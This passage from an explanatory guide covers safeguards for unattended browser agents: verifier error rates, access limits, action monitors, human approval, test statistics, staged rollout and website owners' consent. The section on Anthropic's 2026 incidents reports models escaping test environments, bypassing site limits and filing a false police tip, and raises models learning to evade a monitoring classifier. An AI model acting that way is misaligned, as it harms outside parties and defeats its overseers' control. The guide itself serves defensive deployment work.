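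### Why the agent's success rate matters

How much an operator can trust an accepted run depends on the agent as well as the verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of successful runs and 22% of failed ones. On Microsoft's 140 runs, WebJudge accepted 22% of the failed runs and fewer than 90% of the successful ones.

If 900 of 1,000 runs succeed, the verifier accepts 810 of them and 22 of the 100 failures. Only 2.6% of the 832 accepted runs are failures. It also rejects 90 good runs, more than half of everything it rejects. The same verifier does much worse with a less successful agent:

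| Successful runs out of 1,000 | Accepted runs | Failures among them | Rejected runs | Successes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 832 | 22 (2.6%) | 168 | 90 |
| 500 | 560 | 110 (19.6%) | 440 | 50 |
| 200 | 356 | 176 (49.4%) | 644 | 20 |

If 500 runs succeed, about one in five of the runs the verifier accepts is a failure. On long tasks like those in OSWorld 2.0, where the best agent fully completes fewer than half, the verifier's approval would therefore be much weaker evidence of success than on simple returns.

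The share of accepted runs also misstates the agent's success rate, since the verifier accepts 56% of runs when only 50% succeed. An operator who knows both of the verifier's rates can correct for this:

true success rate = (share accepted − share of failures accepted) / (share of successes accepted − share of failures accepted)

Here that gives (0.56 − 0.22) / (0.90 − 0.22), or 50%. To learn the two rates, the operator needs people to label a sample of both accepted and rejected runs from its own work, because rates from a benchmark may not apply. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 11% of the failures in OSReward as a whole but 30% of those in the hard set. As an agent improves, its remaining errors may be mostly subtle, so an unchanged verifier could become less reliable.

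A stricter verifier accepts fewer failed runs but creates more work. If an agent succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs, a verifier with the Universal Verifier's rates on the 140 runs would accept only one failure instead of 22. But it would also reject 387 runs, 288 of them good. If people review every rejected run, they have more than twice as much work. If the harness instead repeats rejected runs automatically, it will repeat hundreds of returns that had already gone through, and some customers may get two refunds.

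## Limits and oversight for unattended runs

A verifier examines a run after it ends, when the shop may already have refunded the wrong account. In an unattended run, nobody watches or approves the agent's actions as they happen, so the operator has to decide in advance what the agent can reach and what should stop it.

| When | Safeguard | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | List of allowed sites | Visits to unrelated or malicious sites | Mistakes and planted instructions on an allowed site |
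| Before | Separate account with few rights | Anything the account can't do, such as changing bank details | Misuse of the rights it has |
| Before | Spending limit | One large wrong payment | Many small ones, unless there is also a daily total |
| Before | Step limit | Endless loops | Harm done in the first few steps |
| During | Check on each action | Actions that don't match the request | Wrong actions that look right |
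| During | Human confirmation | Irreversible mistakes that the reviewer notices | Mistakes the reviewer approves out of habit |
| During | Stop control | Further damage once someone notices a problem | Damage already done |
| After | Outcome check | False reports of success | Side effects outside the records it reads |
| After | Logs | Repeats of a failure, once they reveal its cause | The first occurrence |
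| After | Reversal | Lasting harm from changes that the site can undo | Payments, emails and leaked data |

### Limits set before a run

A browser agent usually has the same rights as its user. Anthropic's Chrome extension works with the user's existing logins, so an agent in an accountant's browser might be able to reach the payroll and the bank as well as the invoices. Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. Company administrators can restrict the extension to a list of approved sites. By default, the extension can't open adult or pirated content, and it asks permission before opening a financial site.

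It isn't always clear how firm such limits are. Anthropic's help page lists entering sensitive information both among the actions that need the user's confirmation and among those that Claude may not perform at all. An operator who relies on either rule should test what the extension does.

Limits that don't depend on the model's judgement are more predictable. If the accounting system gives the agent an account that can enter invoices but not pay them, the agent can't use that account to pay one, even if it misreads something or follows a hidden instruction. The password manager 1Password can fill in a login without showing Claude the password. An attacker who fools the agent can't get the password from it, but could still misuse the account while the agent is logged in.

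Google has extended the part of Chrome that separates websites from one another, so that an agent can only interact with sites relevant to its task. According to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*, in each session the agent may only read some sites and may also act on others. An agent entering invoices could read a supplier's website but type only into the accounting system. These limits suit repetitive work better than open-ended searches, because an agent looking for the cheapest kettle may need to visit dozens of shops that nobody could list in advance.

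Agents working together can also do things that none of them has permission to do alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for banks to describe and test what an agent may do. It gives the example of one agent that retrieves data, another that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it. A company therefore has to test the agents together.

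### Screening each action

Claude in Chrome originally asked the user to approve every action. Now a classifier checks actions in auto mode, the default, but users can switch back to manual approval. For its own Chrome agent, Google uses a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which can veto an action before the browser carries it out. After a veto, the agent must replan or return control to the user.

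The two checks work from different information. The critic analyses only metadata about the proposed action, according to Google Cloud. Google also isolates it from untrusted web content, so hidden instructions on a page shouldn't reach it directly. But the metadata may leave out what makes an action harmful. Suppose a notice on the return form says that submitting the form cancels the rest of the order. If the critic receives only the information that the agent is about to click "Submit return", it has no basis for blocking the click.

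Anthropic's check has access to the latest screenshot, so it could take the notice into account, but an attacker's text in the screenshot might also mislead it. A buyer would have to test both designs on the same tasks to find out which makes fewer mistakes.

Checks on single actions can also miss problems that are visible only across runs. For example, if two runs each refund the same kettle, each refund matches the customer's request, but the customer is refunded twice.

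### When a person has to approve

Confirmation is most useful before actions that are hard to undo. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into 12 classes, mainly by how reversible they are. The table shows seven of them, with invented examples from invoice entry.

| Action | Can the company reverse it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Nothing to reverse | Open a supplier's invoice |
| Draft for a person | Fully | Fill in an entry for the accountant to save |
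| Write to internal records | Yes | Save the entry as a draft |
| Commit internally | Partly | Post the entry to the accounts |
| Contact someone outside | With difficulty | Email the supplier about a missing number |
| Move money | No | Pay the invoice |
| Change access rights | No, and it increases other risks | Let another account make payments |

Hsu and colleagues consider a fully autonomous read-only agent less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval, judging by the type of action alone. Access to sensitive data can change this comparison, because a read-only agent can still reveal what it has read.

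Developers differ on when their agents ask the user for approval. Chrome's agent pauses before it navigates banking or medical sites, signs in with the password manager, buys something or sends a message, according to Particle.news' *Google Details Layered Chrome Safeguards for Gemini's Agentic Browsing*. Claude in Chrome asks before certain high-risk actions, such as downloading a file. OpenAI's Operator, an early web agent from January 2025, asked the user to confirm significant actions such as placing an order. On sensitive sites such as email, its watch mode also paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. Watch mode can show that someone is present but not that they are paying attention, and it rules out unattended use by design.

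Frequent approval prompts stop being useful because the right response is almost always to approve. Suppose an agent fills in invoices correctly 99% of the time and an accountant reviews 500 a day, of which about five are wrong. At ten seconds each, the reviews take 83 minutes a day, yet clicking "Approve" without reading would be correct 99% of the time. Hsu and colleagues draw on research into automation and driving, which found that people who supervise a reliable system become slow and disengaged and start to approve by reflex.

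They therefore count an agent as supervised only if the approval log shows that people take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, since most of a good agent's proposals should be approved. To test whether reviewers are paying attention, a company can plant harmless but incorrect proposals among the real ones and intercept any that are approved. If the accountant catches only 12 of 20 planted errors, about two of the five real errors each day will probably get through.

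The wording of the confirmation prompt also affects whether the accountant can catch the mistake. "Refund $40 to store credit for order 4417?" shows it, while "Submit this form?" gives very little information.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it tried to remove flawed tasks from its models' training. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks for people to judge, but Anthropic reports that by spring 2026, problems were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in training.

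Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent that acts without human approval, but has strict limits and a tested way to stop safely, may be safer than one that relies on an inattentive person. This is a plausible inference from research on other kinds of automation, but they don't test it on web agents.

### Stopping, undoing and retrying

Besides telling the agent to stop, a stop control should prevent the harness from sending further actions and end the agent's login sessions, in case the run continues anyway. Stopping halfway can cause problems, such as a return that the shop has recorded but not refunded. Hsu and colleagues want autonomous agents to have a defined and tested safe state. For invoice entry, this could mean leaving the entry as a draft, marking it as incomplete and notifying the accountant.

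To undo an agent's work, a company needs a log of every record that each run changed. If an agent has entered 200 invoices under the wrong cost category, the company can use the log to find them all. However, an employee may have corrected or paid some of them since, so an automatic reversal could overwrite those changes. The logs also need protection, because Claude's screenshots capture everything visible in the tabs it uses, which may include other people's personal data. Anthropic may also keep a copy of the screenshot that the action check used.

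Retrying is risky when the agent can't tell whether the first attempt worked. The safest solution is to give each job an identifier that stays the same across attempts. For an invoice, the supplier's name and the invoice number together already provide one. If the accounting system rejects a second entry with the same identifier, the agent can retry without creating a duplicate.

If the system has no such rule, the harness can search for the invoice before each attempt. Two runs can still both find nothing and submit the same invoice, so the harness should give each invoice to only one run at a time and start another attempt only after the earlier one has definitely ended.

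### How many test runs are enough

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of failing on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row all succeed is then

(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent with a failure rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure, so statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is 1% after 300 runs without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000.

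Even one or two failures mean that the test has to be considerably longer:

| Failures in the test | Upper bound | Runs needed for "below 1%" | Runs needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 475 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 630 | About 6,300 |

An agent is likely to pass such a test only if its failure rate is well below the bound. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time meets the 1% target but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A company that wants to approve good agents most of the time should therefore plan a longer test and decide in advance how many failures it will accept.

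The runs also have to be independent and resemble the real work. Suppose 3% of a company's suppliers use an invoice layout that the agent always misreads. If the company tests 30 randomly chosen suppliers ten times each, there is a 40% chance that none of them uses that layout, in which case all 300 runs may succeed. If it tests 300 different suppliers once each, the chance of missing the layout is about 0.01%. Testing in a single afternoon has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how the agent copes when the website is slow or has changed.

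The bound also holds only if the tester notices every failure. If the outcome check misses one failure in five, 300 runs with no detected failures only support a failure rate below 1.25%.

Finally, the result applies only to the agent as tested. Hsu and colleagues propose that earlier results should normally become void if a change to the model or harness could alter the tested behaviour, if the agent starts taking a riskier type of action, or if an important safeguard is removed. A web agent should at least be tested again when a website it uses is redesigned.

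### Running thousands of tasks a day

An agent that runs 10,000 times a day fails about 100 times a day at a 99% success rate, and about ten times at 99.9%. Even 300 test runs without a failure don't rule out a 99% success rate, so a company that relied on them could still see 100 failures on its first day.

A redesigned website can also break every run at once. About seven runs start each minute, so if the change comes at midnight and the staff arrive at eight, more than 3,300 runs will have failed by then. Faults in shared software can likewise affect many agents at once. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a template that grants too many permissions to every agent built from it.

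An automatic halt limits the damage. For example, the harness could divide the runs into batches of 50, check every outcome, and stop as soon as five runs in a batch have failed. If the agent normally fails 1% of the time, this rule would cause a false alarm about once a month. If every run suddenly started to fail, the halt would trigger after at most nine failures, assuming the earlier runs in the batch had succeeded. Runs already in progress would continue, about 35 of them if each takes five minutes, so the halt should also stop those before they submit anything. Some errors, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, are serious enough that a single case justifies a halt.

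This only works for failures that the outcome check detects. To find others, people should review a random sample of runs, including those that passed the check. A 5% sample of 10,000 daily runs contains 500. A fault that affects 40 runs a day has an 87% chance of appearing in that day's sample, but a fault that affects one run a day has only a 5% chance. At two minutes per run, reviewing the sample takes almost 17 hours of work a day.

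New versions of an agent should start with a small share of the work. Suppose a company does 10,000 runs a day and a revised set of instructions fails 10% of the time. Using the new instructions for 1% of the runs causes about ten failures on the first day instead of 1,000. If there are no failures that day, the company has 100 successful runs, which is only enough evidence that the failure rate is below 3%. Reaching 300 runs would take three days, and reaching 3,000 would take a month, unless the company gradually increases the share.

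### What Anthropic changed after its 2026 incidents

In August 2026, Anthropic described how it had responded after Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment, so a configuration error was enough to connect the models to the internet.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations while it added safeguards. It now asks outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards to seal the test environment and confirm that it is sealed before every evaluation. They must also check that each task is solvable, because an impossible task encourages workarounds. The prompt must state which targets, actions and networks are allowed, and phrase these limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if a configuration error gives the model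 access. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and may lead the model to conclude that real websites are simulated.

During evaluations, Anthropic uses a new classifier that checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A business could respond the same way if, for example, an agent that enters invoices tried to open the company's bank account. Anthropic also built a modified version for training, because a model that loses reward whenever the classifier flags it might learn to evade detection.

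Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended automated review to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the scale of such a review. However, even a complete review can detect an attack only after it has happened.

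The August measures were mainly meant to keep models inside their test environments. They might not have prevented the false police tip or the visa applications, because in those cases the models used ordinary forms on the open web. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after disclosing those cases in October. The drawback is that the tests won't include the outages, CAPTCHAs and redesigned pages that agents encounter on live websites. A business whose agents work on other companies' websites can use this safeguard only during testing.

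### Website owners' consent

The safeguards described so far mainly protect the operator and its customers, but the website's owner may not want agents on the site. Amazon and Perplexity, the maker of the AI browser Comet, are in a dispute over who decides whether agents may use a site.

PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that in August 2025 Amazon updated the file that tells automated visitors which parts of its site to avoid, to keep out several AI companies' bots. In a letter to Perplexity that October, Amazon (2025) argued that agents must identify themselves so that a site can monitor them and restrict conduct that harms customers or puts their data at risk. Perplexity declined to give the assistant in its Comet browser a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, and Amazon sued in November.

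Amazon also argued that it must filter out agents' visits before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. But Amazon has commercial interests too. Perplexity accused it of putting advertising ahead of convenient shopping, and Amazon was developing its own AI shopping tools, including one that buys products from other companies' websites.

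A district court barred the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's site in March 2026, but a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the injunction on August 4. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the reasoning. The main US anti-hacking law punishes intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. On the facts before the court, only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The court held that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. It added that a broader reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an AI browser.

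The ruling is narrow and offers less protection to unattended agents. If a developer runs the browser on its own servers, as many services for unattended runs do, the developer's computers contact the website directly, and a court might decide differently. The court also did not decide whether greater autonomy would change the result.

Website owners can still enforce their terms of service under contract law. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ, a data company that collected public data from LinkedIn and won an appeal under the same anti-hacking law. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

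Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its August ruling on the injunction (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On September 21, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling settled only the injunction, because the appeals court had returned the case to the district court.

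Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords or payment details, which are kept in secure storage.

The block began on a Sunday evening, so a business that depended on such an agent to order supplies could have found on Monday morning that every order had failed. Anthropic also makes users of Claude in Chrome responsible for following each website's terms. An operator planning thousands of runs on another owner's site should therefore ask for permission first, or use an official programming interface if the owner offers one. An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, but the owner can also report a problem more easily.

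### Invoice entry, from supervised trial to unattended use

Suppose a company receives 200 invoices a day by email and wants an agent to enter them in its web-based accounting system. The company has checked that the provider's terms allow agents. It gives the agent its own account, which can read the invoice inbox and enter invoices but can't pay them, add suppliers or change bank details. The browser can open only the inbox and the accounting system.

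Before each entry, the harness searches for the supplier and invoice number to prevent duplicates. After each entry, a program reads the stored record and compares it with the purchase order, the company's own record of what it agreed to buy. A person handles any invoice that has no matching purchase order or gives new bank details, which could be a sign of fraud.

The thresholds below are examples. A company should set its own according to what a mistake would cost.

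| Stage | What the agent does | Criteria for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy | Enters 300 past invoices, all from different suppliers, in a copy of the system | No wrong, missing or duplicate entries; the agent also stops and asks on all of 30 planted problem invoices |
| Supervised trial | Fills in the real form, which an accountant checks and saves | 300 invoices without a correction; the accountant catches at least 19 of 20 planted errors |
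| Drafts | Saves drafts on its own; the accountant checks each one before posting it | 1,000 drafts without a serious error; no duplicates after deliberately interrupted runs |
| Limited unattended use | Posts invoices under $500 from known suppliers; the accountant reviews a random 10% | Two months without a serious error in the sample or the monthly accounts; a successful test of the halt and the reversal procedure |
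| Wider unattended use | Posts invoices up to $5,000; the accountant reviews a random 5% | None, but the company repeats the tests after every significant change |

The planted problem invoices include one with new bank details, one that the supplier has sent twice and one whose total doesn't match its items. They show whether the agent asks for help when it should, and the 300 ordinary invoices show whether it asks unnecessarily.

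The 1,000 clean drafts support a serious error rate below 0.3%, or fewer than about three errors in a five-day week. The company might accept that rate because a person still approves every payment, but it couldn't if the agent also paid the invoices. The drafts only count as clean if the accountant would have noticed a mistake, so the planted-error test matters here too.

Suppose that during limited unattended use, the software provider rearranges the form overnight, and the agent starts entering the tax in the discount field. The website accepts the entries, but the stored totals no longer match the purchase orders. After five mismatches in a batch, the harness stops all runs, leaves unfinished entries as drafts and alerts the accountant.

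The accountant uses the log to find the five wrong postings, reverses them and enters the waiting invoices by hand. Meanwhile, the developer corrects the instructions and reruns the 300 test invoices on a copy with the new form. The agent then returns to saving drafts, starting with one invoice in 20, and the accountant once again checks every draft until the agent has met the criteria for that stage.
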